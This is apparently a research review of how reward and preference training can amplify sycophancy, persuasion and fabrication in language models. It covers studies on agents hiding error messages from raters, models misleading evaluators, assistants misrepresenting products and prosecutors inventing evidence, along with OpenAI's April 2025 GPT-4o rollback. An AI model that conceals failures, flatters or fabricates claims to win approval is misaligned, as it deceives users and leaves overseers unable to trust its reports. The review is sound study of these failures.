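The covariance is taken over the answers the starting model would give. For a behaviour that is present or absent, the approximation becomes β · p(1 − p) · Δ, where p is the behaviour's starting frequency and Δ is the difference in average reward between answers with it and answers without it. The factor p(1 − p) is largest at p = 50%, where it is 0.25, and falls to 0.16 at 20% and about 0.02 at 2%.

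Training can spread a behaviour that earns no reward itself if it tends to occur in answers that score well. Suppose a reward model gives long answers higher scores, and a language model's long answers contain more invented details than its short ones. Training will then increase the invented details, although no rater liked them. Another model might write at length mainly when it has a lot of reliable information, and the same reward would make that model more accurate.

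Average rewards predict the direction of change only when optimisation pressure is weak. Under strong pressure, a few answers with very high scores can matter more than all the rest. Suppose half of a model's answers agree with a user's false belief, and each scores 1. The other half correct the user. Of these, 95% score 0, but 5% are unusually clear and score 3. With β = 1, agreement rises from 50% to 58%. With β = 2, it falls to 26%, because training makes the few excellent corrections much more common. The reverse can also happen, so a developer who sees sycophancy fall under light training cannot assume that it will keep falling.

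Counting raters' votes can mislead in a similar way. Suppose 90% of agreeing answers beat a typical correction 60% of the time, while the other 10% are so fawning that they lose 99% of the time. Raters then choose the agreeing answer in 54% of comparisons, but agreeing answers score slightly lower than the correction on average, because a 99% loss rate corresponds to a very large score gap under the Bradley–Terry formula. Shapira and colleagues prove that even a much larger majority in favour of agreement does not guarantee that a reward model will score agreement higher on average.

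Best-of-N has its own version of the covariance result. The change in a behaviour is

N · Cov(g, U^(N−1)),

where U is the share of the starting model's answers that score no higher than the answer in question. This formula describes best-of-N exactly, and it contains only an answer's rank, not its score. A wrong answer that always scores 0.01 more than the right one therefore gains as much as one that always scores 5 more. In either case, best-of-N returns the wrong answer whenever it appears among the N draws, which happens with probability 1 − (1 − p)^N. From a starting frequency of 20%, the wrong answer reaches 59% with four draws and 97% with sixteen. From 2%, it reaches 8% and 28%. In practice, scores also vary with the wording, so some versions of the right answer outscore some versions of the wrong one, and the rise is slower.

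### How often reward models favour agreement

To test this account, Shapira and colleagues used factual questions from a sycophancy test by Sharma and colleagues. In some prompts, the user suggested a wrong answer and added "but I'm really not sure". In others, the user responded to the assistant's first answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" For each prompt, the researchers generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user, then scored them using three open reward models with 0.4 to 7 billion parameters.

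On roughly 30% to 40% of prompts, the agreeing answers scored higher on average than the corrections. The share was slightly larger when the user challenged the assistant's first answer, and similar for all three reward models.

Next, the researchers applied best-of-N to a separate model trained with supervised fine-tuning but not reinforcement learning. As N grew, sycophantic answers became more common on the prompts where the reward favoured agreement and less common on the rest, where the model became more truthful.

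An overall average can hide both changes. Suppose a model agrees with a false belief 20% of the time on every prompt, and the reward favours agreement by 0.5 on 35% of prompts and correction by 0.5 on the rest. With β = 2, agreement rises to 40% on the first group of prompts and falls to 8% on the others. The overall rate is still about 20%, so a developer who tracked only that figure would conclude that training had no effect. With β = 10, the overall rate rises to nearly 35%, because the model agrees almost every time on the prompts where the reward favours agreement and almost never on the others.

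The figure of 30% to 40% is less solid than the two opposite trends. Shapira and colleagues obtained the agreeing answers by instructing a model to support the user's stance and not to admit that it could be wrong, and the corrections by telling it that its "top priority is factual accuracy". The agreeing answers may therefore have sounded more assertive or encouraging, and reward models score confident wording higher regardless of content. The researchers acknowledge this and did not control for length or sentiment. Not every prompt contained a real error either, as one asks for the assistant's favourite colour. But the answers in the best-of-N test came from a model without these instructions, and the measured preferences still predicted the direction in which its behaviour would change.

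Evidence from reinforcement learning itself is thinner. Shapira and colleagues found that one model was more sycophantic after training than before, over the full set of prompts. In 2023, Sharma and colleagues optimised answers against the reward model used to train Claude 2, and some kinds of sycophancy increased while others decreased. They also ran best-of-N with a version of that reward model that was given each conversation with an added user request for truthful answers. This version selected more truthful answers than the original did, so the reward model could apparently recognise truth better than its ordinary scores suggested.

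Shapira and colleagues expect the bias to be strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answers, since that person may hold the mistaken belief. They have tested neither this conjecture nor the penalty on agreement that they derive to cancel the amplification.

### When raters see only part of what happened

So far, the reward has depended on an answer that the rater could read in full. But an agent that installs software or searches the web does most of its work out of sight, and the rater may see only a log or a summary. In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) distinguish G, the true value of what happened, from G_obs, the value that the rater would estimate from the visible part. Ordinary training on such ratings maximises the average of G_obs.

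In one of their examples, an agent has to install two pieces of software and can redirect error messages so they never reach the log. Suppose, for illustration, that the second installation works half the time. A success is worth 2 to the user, a failure with a visible error message is worth −1, and a hidden failure is worth −2 because the user discovers it later. Not attempting the installation is worth 0. An agent that shows its errors is worth 0.5 × 2 − 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 on average, while one that hides them is worth 0.5 × 2 − 0.5 × 2 = 0.

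If a log doesn't mention the second installation, the agent may have hidden a failure or never tried. A rater who thinks there is only a 10% chance of a hidden failure values such a log at −0.2. Hiding errors then has an apparent value of 0.5 × 2 − 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.9, which is more than 0.5, so training teaches the agent to hide them. Training stops favouring this once the rater puts the chance of a hidden failure above 50%. Suspicion protects the rater as it protects a buyer who assumes the worst about a hidden star certificate.

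Lang and colleagues call this behaviour deceptive inflation. They define the overestimation error as G_obs − G when that is positive and as zero otherwise. A policy shows deceptive inflation if, compared with the truly best policy, it looks better to the rater and has a larger average overestimation error. The definition does not require intent to deceive.

A rater who is too suspicious can lead an agent to show more work than the user wants. Suppose a successful installation leaves no message, and the rater takes this to mean that the agent skipped the job. The agent then gets a better rating by printing a long, detailed log, even though the user would rather not read one. Lang and colleagues use the term overjustification for a policy that stops the rater from underestimating it but is worth less to the user than the best policy. Written answers might similarly include long displays of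 sources and working that add nothing to the substance.

The main theorem shows that if the truly best policy does not get the best possible ratings, any policy that does must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. The proof assumes that there are unlimited comparisons, that the rater's choices follow a Bradley–Terry formula, and that events fully determine what the rater sees. The theorem does not predict how large either problem will be. In small simulations with an artificial rater, the agent switched between hiding and showing errors exactly where the theory predicted.

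### Wrong answers that evaluators accept

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether training on flawed rewards makes errors harder for people to catch. They trained two models of about 7 billion parameters each. Llama 2 answered questions about long stories by choosing one of two answers and writing an argument for it. DeepSeek-Coder wrote programs to solve competition-style problems.

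For the reading task, the researchers tried two reward models, one trained on people's judgements of similar arguments and the other on votes in Chatbot Arena. For the programming task, they used no ratings and rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests for its problem. This imitated the human evaluators in a pilot study, who had checked each program with an average of 2.4 simple tests. The researchers counted a program as correct only if it passed every test for its problem, an average of 34.

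They then asked people to judge answers that the models had written before and after this training, to 250 questions from each task. For the reading task, 35 experienced readers had three minutes per question and could consult the story. For the programming task, ten students had ten minutes per program and could run it on tests of their own. Both groups earned more for correct judgements. The second column of the table shows how much more often they judged an answer to be correct if the model wrote it after training. The last two columns show how often they accepted a wrong answer, on questions that the model got wrong both before and after training.

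| Task and reward | Change in approval (points) | Wrong answers accepted before | Wrong answers accepted after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgements of arguments | +6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | +9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two easy tests | +14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The share of correct answers hardly changed. Before training, the model's arguments for wrong answers were often self-contradictory or relied on irrelevant evidence. Afterwards they were more consistent, and their invented quotations and statistics were more convincing. Wrong programs had usually failed the first test a student wrote. After training, some passed all three to five of the student's tests, and the programs were harder to read. The students spent slightly longer on the later programs (558 seconds, compared with 540), so they had not become careless.

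Wen and colleagues also trained models with actual correctness as the reward. These models became more accurate, and their remaining errors misled evaluators far less often. This suggests that the flawed rewards caused the problem, not reinforcement learning in general.

Other researchers took the result as evidence about ordinary training. *The Policy Cliff* (2025), a theoretical paper on how small flaws in a reward can cause large changes in behaviour, calls it a "powerful, real-world demonstration". But Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found two problems with the reading task that the original paper had not mentioned. The reward models never received the story, and the model being trained received only about the first 480 tokens (word fragments) of stories that average about 5,000.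 When Chandna and colleagues asked GPT-4o to compare the full and shortened stories, it classified 86% to 88% of the questions as unanswerable from the shortened version. In their rerun of the original set-up, the trained model gave the same letter (A or B) about 98% of the time.

They then repeated the training with the Chatbot Arena reward, but gave the full story to both the policy and the reward model. They also replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1 and had the model give its reasoning before its answer. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas it had stayed near 50% in the original experiment. When they shortened the stories again but kept the other changes, accuracy remained close to chance, so access to the full story explains most of the improvement. Even with the shortened stories, accuracy no longer fell as the reward rose, which suggests that the original pattern also depended on the older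 model or the lack of reasoning.

This rerun covers only one of the three experiments, and Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human evaluation. The improved model still got 28% of questions wrong, and nobody has measured whether those errors became more convincing. The programming experiment had a milder version of the same fault, with about a third of the problem descriptions cut short. In *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, another version of their critique, the same three researchers write that they would be somewhat surprised if such faults explained most of the effect in programming.

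In a reply printed in that version, Wen and colleagues argue that cutting off long inputs is common in training, and that they withheld the story from the reward model to imitate people who don't have time to check a long text. The second point has some force, because many raters judge answers without reading the sources. But it does not explain why the policy should be unable to read the story either.

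The formula for the best policy helps to explain both results. A model that cannot read the story has to guess, so each answer starts with a probability near 50%, where a bias can shift it most. A reward model without the story cannot score truth directly, so the policy can reliably raise its score only by arguing better. Once both models had the story, giving the right answer also raised the score. Wen and colleagues presented their findings as the result of standard practice, but that claim now looks much weaker for the reading task. The findings are still good evidence of what can happen when neither the policy nor the reward model has access to the facts.

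### Claims that a customer cannot check

In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) deliberately limited what the rater knew. They simulated a shop in which an assistant helps a customer choose between three products. The assistant can see a table of features, but the customer sees at most the price. Llama 3.1 (70 billion parameters) played the customer and chose the better of two conversations. In the ordinary training, it chose before learning whether the product had the features the customer wanted. Liang and colleagues trained Llama 2 (7 billion parameters) and Llama 3 (8 billion parameters) on these choices.

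As training went on, the simulated customer's satisfaction rose while the real value of its purchases fell. Liang and colleagues scored that value as 1 for the cheapest suitable product, less for a more expensive suitable one, 0 for buying nothing and −1 for an unsuitable product. For Llama 2, the average eventually became negative, so the customer would have done better to buy nothing.

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bullshit*, then examined the trained assistants' claims. They took the cheapest product in each of 1,200 shopping scenarios and varied the information the assistant had about the feature the customer had asked for. The table shows how often Llama 3 told the customer that the product had the feature.

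| What the assistant's table showed | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Feature present | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Feature not specified | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| Feature absent | 11.8% | 67.9% |

If the three situations are equally common, the assistant's table originally confirmed 73% of its claims that a product had the feature. After training, this fell to 39%, barely better than the 33% a customer could expect without asking the assistant.

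These figures fit the theory fairly well. If training rewards a positive claim by the same amount whatever the facts are, it should multiply the odds of that claim by the same factor in each situation. Training multiplied the odds by about 21 where the feature was unspecified and by about 16 where it was absent, a modest but statistically significant difference. Where the feature was present, the factor was only about 6, so a fixed bonus for positive claims does not fully explain the figures.

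The assistant still seemed to know the facts after training. Liang and colleagues asked it multiple-choice questions about whether a claim was true and treated the probability it gave as its belief. They defined a "bullshit index", named after the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's term for speech that is indifferent to truth. The index is 1 − |r|, where r is the correlation between the assistant's beliefs and what it told the customer. It is 0 when claims follow beliefs perfectly and 1 when the two are unrelated. Training raised the index by 0.285, mostly because the assistant's claims changed rather than its beliefs.

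Training also increased paltering, which means misleading someone with statements that are literally true, such as praising a fund's past returns without mentioning its risks. Before training, a conversation with paltering was worth 0.49 less to the customer than one without it, with other kinds of misleading language held constant. After training, the difference was 0.89, larger than for any other kind. Serra-Garcia's readers also formed false beliefs from summaries that contained few false statements.

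The labels for misleading language are much less reliable than the counts of false claims. People who labelled the same answers agreed only slightly more often than they would by chance, although the AI judge that produced the results matched the majority's label 70% to 90% of the time. Paltering and unverified claims each rose by more than 55% in the shop, but every kind of misleading language rose by only 4% to 10% on political questions and on a broader set of 2,400 advice scenarios.

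All the feedback in this training came from a simulated customer who could not check the facts. Real customers might be more sceptical, and a reward model trained on many kinds of rating would probably not favour positive claims so strongly. The models are also small and old. Neither Wen and colleagues nor Liang and colleagues trained anything newer than Llama 3, and the 2026 rerun of the reading task used a model from 2024, so the size of these effects in current assistants is unknown.

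However, Liang and colleagues tested whether the customer's ignorance was the cause. In a second version of the training, the simulated customer learned how the purchase had turned out before choosing between the conversations. Satisfaction still rose, and so did the real value of the purchases. For example, when a customer wanted a television with 8K resolution and the shop had none, the assistant trained on immediate ratings claimed that two products had it, while the assistant trained on ratings given after the purchase said that none did.

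## Training directly on an audience's choices

The simulated customer in the shop was supposed to judge how well an assistant had helped. A company that wants to sell headphones or win votes could skip that judgement and train its model on whether people buy or vote. The reward would then depend entirely on the audience's response, and accuracy would matter only as far as it affected that response. Researchers have tried this with simulated and real audiences. In 2025, OpenAI made users' reactions one part of the reward for ChatGPT.

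### Simulated buyers, voters and users

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two open 8-billion-parameter models, Qwen3 and Llama 3.1, to write sales pitches from Amazon's descriptions of electronic products, campaign statements from congressional candidates' biographies, and social media posts from news articles. GPT-4o-mini played an audience of 20 characters, each with its own biography. The model being trained wrote two messages about the same product, candidate or article, and each character commented on both and chose one.

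The first training method, rejection fine-tuning, trains the model to imitate the message that most characters chose, along with the reasoning the model wrote before it, and discards the other message. This is best-of-N with N = 2 and an audience in place of the reward model, followed by training on the results. The second method, text feedback, adds training to predict what all 20 characters wrote about the two messages. These comments may identify the phrase that won the vote, which the vote alone can't show. Neither method compares a message with the source material.

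El and Zou then tested the trained models against their untrained versions on 1,024 new products, candidates or articles. The table shows the trained model's share of the audience's choices, in percentage points above 50%.

| Model and training | Sales | Elections | Social media |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, rejection fine-tuning | +0.1 | +2.4 | +5.4 |
| Qwen, text feedback | +0.5 | +3.0 | +7.5 |
| Llama, rejection fine-tuning | +6.3 | +4.2 | +2.8 |
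| Llama, text feedback | +5.9 | +4.9 | +2.4 |

GPT-4o also compared each message with its source and looked for harmful behaviour. The next table gives the percentage of messages it flagged.

| Behaviour | Model | Before training | Rejection fine-tuning | Text feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation in sales | Qwen | 0.91 | 1.43 | 1.27 |
| | Llama | 2.28 | 2.41 | 2.60 |
| Disinformation in elections | Qwen | 5.70 | 6.97 | 7.23 |
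| | Llama | 5.08 | 6.41 | 6.41 |
| Populism in elections | Qwen | 26.69 | 30.01 | 29.87 |
| | Llama | 23.02 | 24.45 | 24.97 |
| Disinformation on social media | Qwen | 1.66 | 3.97 | 4.79 |
| | Llama | 7.78 | 6.64 | 5.53 |
| Unsafe encouragement on social media | Qwen | 1.60 | 1.69 | 1.86 |
| | Llama | 0.98 | 1.24 | 1.37 |

Nine of the ten rows show an increase, even though the models were instructed to stay truthful. But most of the rates are low and most of the changes are small. Qwen's 57% relative increase in misrepresentation after rejection fine-tuning is about five more pitches in 1,024, and its sales hardly improved. If the messages are treated as independent, Qwen's increase in social media disinformation is three to four times its standard error, while every other increase in the table is less than twice its standard error. Populism is also a poor measure of accuracy, since a speech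 can attack the elite without containing a false statement.

For elections and sales, the abstract pairs gains in audience appeal with harms that came from a different model or training method. The 4.9% gain in vote share came from Llama trained with text feedback, while the 22.3% increase in disinformation and 12.5% increase in populism came from Qwen trained with rejection fine-tuning. Both sales figures are Llama's, but the 6.3-point gain came from rejection fine-tuning and the 14.0% increase in misrepresentation came from text feedback. Rejection fine-tuning raised misrepresentation by 5.7% in relative terms, from 2.28% of pitches to 2.41%. The social media figures both come from Qwen trained with text feedback, whose win rate rose 7.5 points while the share of its posts containing disinformation nearly tripled.

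Selection alone is unlikely to produce an increase that large. Choosing the better of two messages can at most double the frequency of a behaviour, because the behaviour has two chances to appear. Doubling would have taken Qwen's disinformation rate from 1.66% to 3.3%, but text feedback took it to 4.79%. The model may have learned a broader habit that leads to errors, such as giving exact details. El and Zou's examples fit this explanation. The untrained model's post about a bombing in Quetta gave no casualty figures. After rejection fine-tuning, the post correctly reported at least 78 deaths, and after text feedback it reported 80. Across the same three versions, a pitch for a watch case went from not mentioning the material to "high-quality materials" and then to silicone, which the product description did not mention.

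Disinformation in Llama's social media posts fell under both methods. Training reinforces whatever tends to accompany winning messages, so the drop may have occurred because Llama's made-up claims were more common in its duller posts. Llama also had more room to improve, since 7.78% of its posts contained disinformation before training, nearly five times Qwen's rate.

El and Zou repeated the experiment with characters described only by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a city. Sales misrepresentation and populism again increased, by 18% and 19% on average. Election disinformation did not change on average, and unsafe encouragement fell by 6%. Of the 20 combinations of model, method and behaviour, 13 showed an increase, compared with 18 for the first audience. Qwen's rate of social media disinformation again reached 4.79% after training with text feedback, but this time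 the untrained model's rate was 2.70%. The untrained model had not learned from either audience, so the difference between its rates in the two experiments suggests that chance can shift these rates by about a percentage point.

El and Zou also showed people pairs of product descriptions, one from the untrained Llama and one from the version trained with text feedback, and asked which made them more likely to buy. Participants chose the trained model's description in 520 of 925 cases (56.2%), almost exactly what the simulation had predicted. Misrepresentation can explain very little of this preference. Training raised the share of pitches containing it by only 0.3 percentage points, so even if every extra case had turned a certain loss into a certain win, it would have added only 0.3 points to a gain of about six.

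### More claims and more errors

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) identified the number of factual claims a model makes as one likely source of appeal. In three experiments, 76,977 adults in the United Kingdom discussed political issues with one of 19 models, which tried to persuade most of them. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average. Participants rated their agreement with statements about the issue on a 100-point scale. The persuasive effect is the difference between their final opinions and those of a control group that had no such conversation.

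The researchers used 56,283 conversations to train a version of GPT-4o as a reward model that predicted how far a reply would move a person's opinion. In later conversations, the persuading model drafted at least 12 replies at each turn, and the participant saw the one with the highest predicted effect. With two Llama 3.1 models, this selection increased the persuasive effect by 2.32 points and lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.22 percentage points. The smaller model, which has 8 billion parameters, improved from an effect of about 6 points to about 9, making it at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o.

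Accuracy rose by 4.89 points when Hackenburg and colleagues instead trained the Llama models to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations, whereas choosing each reply for its predicted effect had lowered it. The imitation training did not significantly change persuasion. Choosing replies by predicted effect increased persuasion less in models that their developers had already trained extensively, such as GPT-4.5 and Grok 3. The average gain was only 0.63 points, perhaps because such a model's drafts are too similar for the choice to matter much.

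Hackenburg and colleagues told the models to use one of eight strategies, including storytelling and moral appeals. Supplying facts and evidence was the most effective, moving opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a plain instruction to be persuasive. The researchers also counted the claims in each conversation that a fact-checker could test, a measure they call information density. Across the strategies, each additional claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. Differences in the number of claims accounted for an estimated 44% of the variation in persuasive effect across all conditions.

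The number of claims does not fully explain the reward model's effect on persuasion. With the reward model, the Llama models made 1.15 more claims per conversation. At 0.3 points of persuasion per claim, that would add about 0.35 points, but the observed gain was 2.32. The 0.3 rate comes from comparing strategies and may not apply here, but the reward model probably also selected for unmeasured qualities.

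A version of GPT-4o with web search rated 81% of the claims accurate, and its ratings correlated closely (0.84) with those of professional fact-checkers. But Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that the most persuasive combinations of model, strategy and training would produce 22.1 claims per conversation, 29.7% of them inaccurate, compared with averages of 5.6 claims and 16.0%. A person would therefore hear about 15.5 accurate claims and 6.6 inaccurate ones per conversation, instead of about 4.7 and 0.9.

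The false claims do not seem to have caused the persuasion. When the researchers told the largest Llama model to make up information, its claims became less accurate but no more persuasive. This was a weak test, because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. Across all the conditions, though, the number of false claims also did not predict how far opinions moved once the researchers controlled for the total number of claims. If errors are a by-product, a model that could produce as many claims without the errors would persuade just as well, but the reward would not favour that accuracy.

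### Invented evidence in the courtroom

In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026) gave a persuader a fixed set of facts, whereas a model arguing about politics can draw on everything it learned in training. They used records of trials held between 1674 and 1913 at the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court. One model played the prosecutor and received a list of the evidence. A second model, Qwen3.5 with 35 billion parameters, played a juror and reported its probability of convicting after each of three exchanges.

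The main experiments used versions of Qwen3 with 4 and 8 billion parameters as prosecutors, and rewarded them with

r = μ₃ − μ₀ + 0.1 · f,

where μ₀ is the juror's initial probability of convicting, μ₃ is its final one and f is a score for following the required format. A neutral juror started at 0.5 and a stubborn one at 0.1. After 100 steps of reinforcement learning, the smaller prosecutor raised the stubborn juror's probability by 0.86, up from 0.49 before training. The larger one also reached 0.86, up from 0.37. The most either could have gained was 0.9.

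Before training, prosecutors made about one claim per game that the evidence did not support, but after training against the stubborn juror they made more than six. One case concerned Francis Smith, accused in 1804 of murdering a man in Hammersmith, where rumours of a ghost had frightened people. The model told the juror that nobody had reported seeing a phantom that night, which was not in the evidence. This behaviour also carried over to games the models had never trained on, in which they persuaded someone to view a house or change their diet.

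These results seem to conflict with Hackenburg and colleagues' finding that fabrication did not help. Wei and colleagues found that, after allowing for the strength of each case, false information was among the tactics most strongly associated with a large change in the juror's belief. The fixed list of evidence may explain the difference. If a persuader gains by making more claims, a model discussing politics can add true ones, but a prosecutor who has used all the evidence can only invent them. Also, one study's audience was human and the other's was a language model.

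Logical argument was also associated with larger changes in the juror's belief, so the reward did not require dishonesty. It did not distinguish between honest and dishonest tactics, and Wei and colleagues suggest that training amplified whichever successful tactics were easiest to discover.

Making the juror stubborn did not protect it from false information. By the end of training, prosecutors used false information in 73% of games against a neutral juror and in nearly all games against a stubborn one. The stubborn juror needed more convincing but, unlike the suspicious buyer in the theory of disclosure, it did not assume the worst, so prosecutors could convince it by inventing more.

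Wei and colleagues also tested whether the prosecutor models could identify their own invented claims as false. They took claims from different stages of training and asked the models whether each was a true fact about the case. Claims from later in training were easier to identify as false, but models from later in training were worse at identifying any given claim. They also did worse when asked during the trial than when asked separately. Some of the inventions therefore look like failures to notice that a claim had no support, rather than deliberate deception.

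Liu, Shen and colleagues (2026) made this kind of training more effective in *Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion*. After each turn, they put three yes-or-no questions to a simulated listener, in a copy of the conversation that the persuader never sees, and reward the persuader for any increase in the listener's probability of answering yes. The questions cover whether the persuader understands the listener's worries, whether it is persuasive, and whether the listener has become more open to the proposal, but not whether the persuader's claims are true. A model with 4 billion parameters trained this way won full agreement in 52.5% of conversations, compared with 35.8% for the best model trained without these questions and 25.8% for the best model that had received neither kind of training.

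### Making dishonest tactics expensive

Wei and colleagues tried to remove the dishonesty while keeping the persuasion. They started with a list of 42 tactics and classed 11 of them as misaligned. Some of the 11, such as false information and misrepresentation, distort the facts, while others, such as threats and false claims of authority, apply pressure.

Explaining the list to the prosecutor helped a little at first. Training it on examples of honest persuasion helped more, and examples from OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini cut the number of misaligned tactics per game by 45% for the smaller prosecutor and 16% for the larger. But most of the benefit disappeared once the models were trained for persuasion alone. In some games, the model's reasoning identified which tactics the instructions prohibited, but the model used them anyway.

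The researchers had more success when they changed the reward. They subtracted 0.3 for each misaligned tactic that an AI judge found in a game, so a tactic increased the reward only if it raised the juror's probability of convicting by more than 0.3. After 200 steps, prosecutors given the list of tactics in their instructions used 57% fewer misaligned tactics with the smaller model and 55% fewer with the larger one. When training also began with GPT-5.4-mini's examples, the reductions were 72% and 60%.

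The prosecutors' persuasiveness improved less when they were also trained to be honest. With both the penalties and the examples, the change in the juror's belief grew by 31% for the smaller model and 49% for the larger, compared with about 76% and 132% after training for persuasion alone, though the starting points may not have been identical. The two small models still ended with a balance of honesty and persuasion comparable to that of the far more capable GPT-5.4-mini and GPT-5.5.

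The penalty reduced pressure tactics more than distortions. One reason may be that it counts each tactic once per game, so a prosecutor that has already invented one claim faces no further penalty for inventing more. In Kartik's theory, by contrast, sellers lose more with each further exaggeration. Penalising every invented claim would remove this difference. The improvement may also be overstated, because the same Qwen3.5 model acted as juror, applied the penalties and counted the remaining violations. The prosecutors may have learned to invent claims in ways that it overlooks.

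Extra training on labelled examples taught the models to identify invented claims almost perfectly, but they still used about as many misaligned tactics as before. The penalised models became more honest without getting much better at spotting invented claims.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, on 25 April 2025. Users soon noticed that it flattered them. It also encouraged their anger, endorsed their doubts and urged them to act on impulse. The company began to withdraw it on 28 April. ChatGPT then had 500 million weekly users.

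OpenAI trains ChatGPT on several reward signals, including whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like them, according to its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes, including how the model used its memory of past conversations, had together weakened the main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". It added that user feedback can favour agreeable answers and had probably amplified the shift towards sycophancy.

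When reward signals are combined in a weighted sum, a new signal can change which answer scores higher even if the old one stays the same. Suppose a user describes a poor business plan, and the main signal scores a candid answer 0.4 higher than a flattering one, while user votes score the flattering one 0.6 higher. If the main signal has a weight of 0.7 and the votes 0.3, the candid answer leads by 0.28 − 0.18 = 0.10, but with equal weights the flattering answer leads by 0.30 − 0.20 = 0.10. Training then pushes the model further towards the higher-scoring answer. OpenAI did not publish the weights it used.

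The votes were not entirely new either. OpenAI's shorter first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, describes thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback as a regular part of how the company shapes its models' behaviour, and blames the sycophancy on too much attention to "short-term feedback". GPT-4o had also changed before the April update. Hackenburg and colleagues found that the 27 March 2025 version was 3.5 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, and that its share of accurate claims was 12.5 points lower. They could not tell which part of OpenAI's training was responsible.

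OpenAI's tests missed the problem partly because they relied on the same kind of evidence as the new reward. Before the release, a small group of users tried the update, and their votes, choices between answers and usage showed that they liked it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the company had no test for sycophancy at the time and chose to trust the users, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

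OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before each release and to treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking one. It also planned to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, a commentary posted on the forum LessWrong, objects that the company never promised to stop using votes as a reward and use them only for evaluation.

The *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that OpenAI later trained directly against sycophancy, scoring answers to realistic conversations for sycophancy and using the score as a reward signal. On a fixed set of test conversations, the score fell from 0.145 for GPT-4o to 0.052 for the standard GPT-5 model and 0.040 for the version that reasons at length. In early trials with real users, sycophantic answers were 69% less common among free users and 75% less common among paying ones. If similar graders supplied both the reward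 and the test results, the improvement may be somewhat smaller than it looks, but grading alone is unlikely to explain a fall of that size.

OpenAI still trained part of GPT-5 on users' choices. Its router, which decides whether a fast model or a slower one answers, was trained continuously on which answers users preferred and when they switched models, as well as on measured correctness.

Using a score for sycophancy reduces only the kind of appeal it measures, and OpenAI has since had to correct other kinds. TechRound's *ChatGPT Has Been Flattering You and It Could Be Costing Your Business* reports that OpenAI updated GPT-5.3 in March 2026 to remove "teaser-style phrasing", such as "You'll never believe…". A reward for keeping people in the conversation would produce such phrases, though they could have other causes. Two months later, an OpenAI research lead quoted in Thurrott's *OpenAI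 Updates GPT-5.5 Instant for Response Style and Quality* announced a version of GPT-5.5 Instant that used fewer bullet points and was less sycophantic and more factual. In November, Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026) still highlighted sycophancy among the subjects of the latest changes to the document that sets out how OpenAI wants its models to behave.

### What each audience could check

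El and Zou's simulated buyers had the least information. They saw two pitches without the product description, so they could not tell an invented silicone case from a real one. El and Zou expect real users to know more and to punish some invented claims, which might reduce the harm.

The people in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments knew something about British politics and could recognise some false claims. But the reward depended on their change of opinion, and nobody asked them whether the claims were true. They also had little time to judge, since a nine-minute conversation with 22 claims allows about 25 seconds to read and consider each one. A buyer with limited attention has the same problem with a salesman, but a model can produce new claims much faster.

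In the Old Bailey games, a list of the evidence would have exposed every invention. Qwen3.5 found the inventions when Wei and colleagues asked it to compare the prosecutor's claims with that list, yet such claims persuaded the same model when it played the juror. The juror could therefore have caught many of them, but its role in the game did not lead it to check. A developer who trains on an audience's choices should not assume that an audience able to check claims will do so.

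ChatGPT's users could not check whether their plans deserved the model's praise, but they could recognise its tone, and within days OpenAI could tell that something was wrong. Flattery is easier to notice over many answers than in one, where it may seem kind and earn a thumbs-up. An invented statistic is harder to catch this way because each user sees a different one, and most have no reason to doubt it. Public complaints are therefore a better safeguard against an annoying manner than against plausible errors.

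The largest rise in false claims came in the courtroom, but the studies differed as much in their amount of training as in their audiences. El and Zou trained for a single pass on the winners of two-way contests, Hackenburg and colleagues only chose among drafts, and Wei and colleagues ran 100 steps of reinforcement learning. Liang and colleagues' simulated shop is cleaner evidence that checking matters, because it kept the customer the same and varied whether they learned how a purchase had turned out. A similar test in the courtroom would train one prosecutor against a juror that compares every claim with the evidence before reporting its belief, and another against a juror that does not.

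## Deployed models that compete to be chosen

A company can ask a finished model, such as Claude or Gemini, to win customers without training it on their choices. The model's parameters stay the same, so any overclaiming comes from how it already responds to competition.

In *Toolflation*, Tang, Bai and colleagues (2026) tested this in a market where language models were both the sellers and the buyers. They traded real programs that collect data from Amazon or Instagram. An AI agent that needs a product's rating can call such a program, and it usually picks one by reading the short descriptions that vendors publish. The researchers use "toolflation" to mean growth in what those descriptions claim.

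### A market of real tools

Tang and colleagues took ten popular tools for each platform from the online store Apify. All ten Amazon tools were presented as sources of Amazon data, but only two collected general product data. Of the rest, one was a database of sellers' contact details, and the others covered search results, bestseller lists or reviews. The researchers then combined 30 products with 12 fields, such as price, rating and bestseller rank, to make 360 questions.

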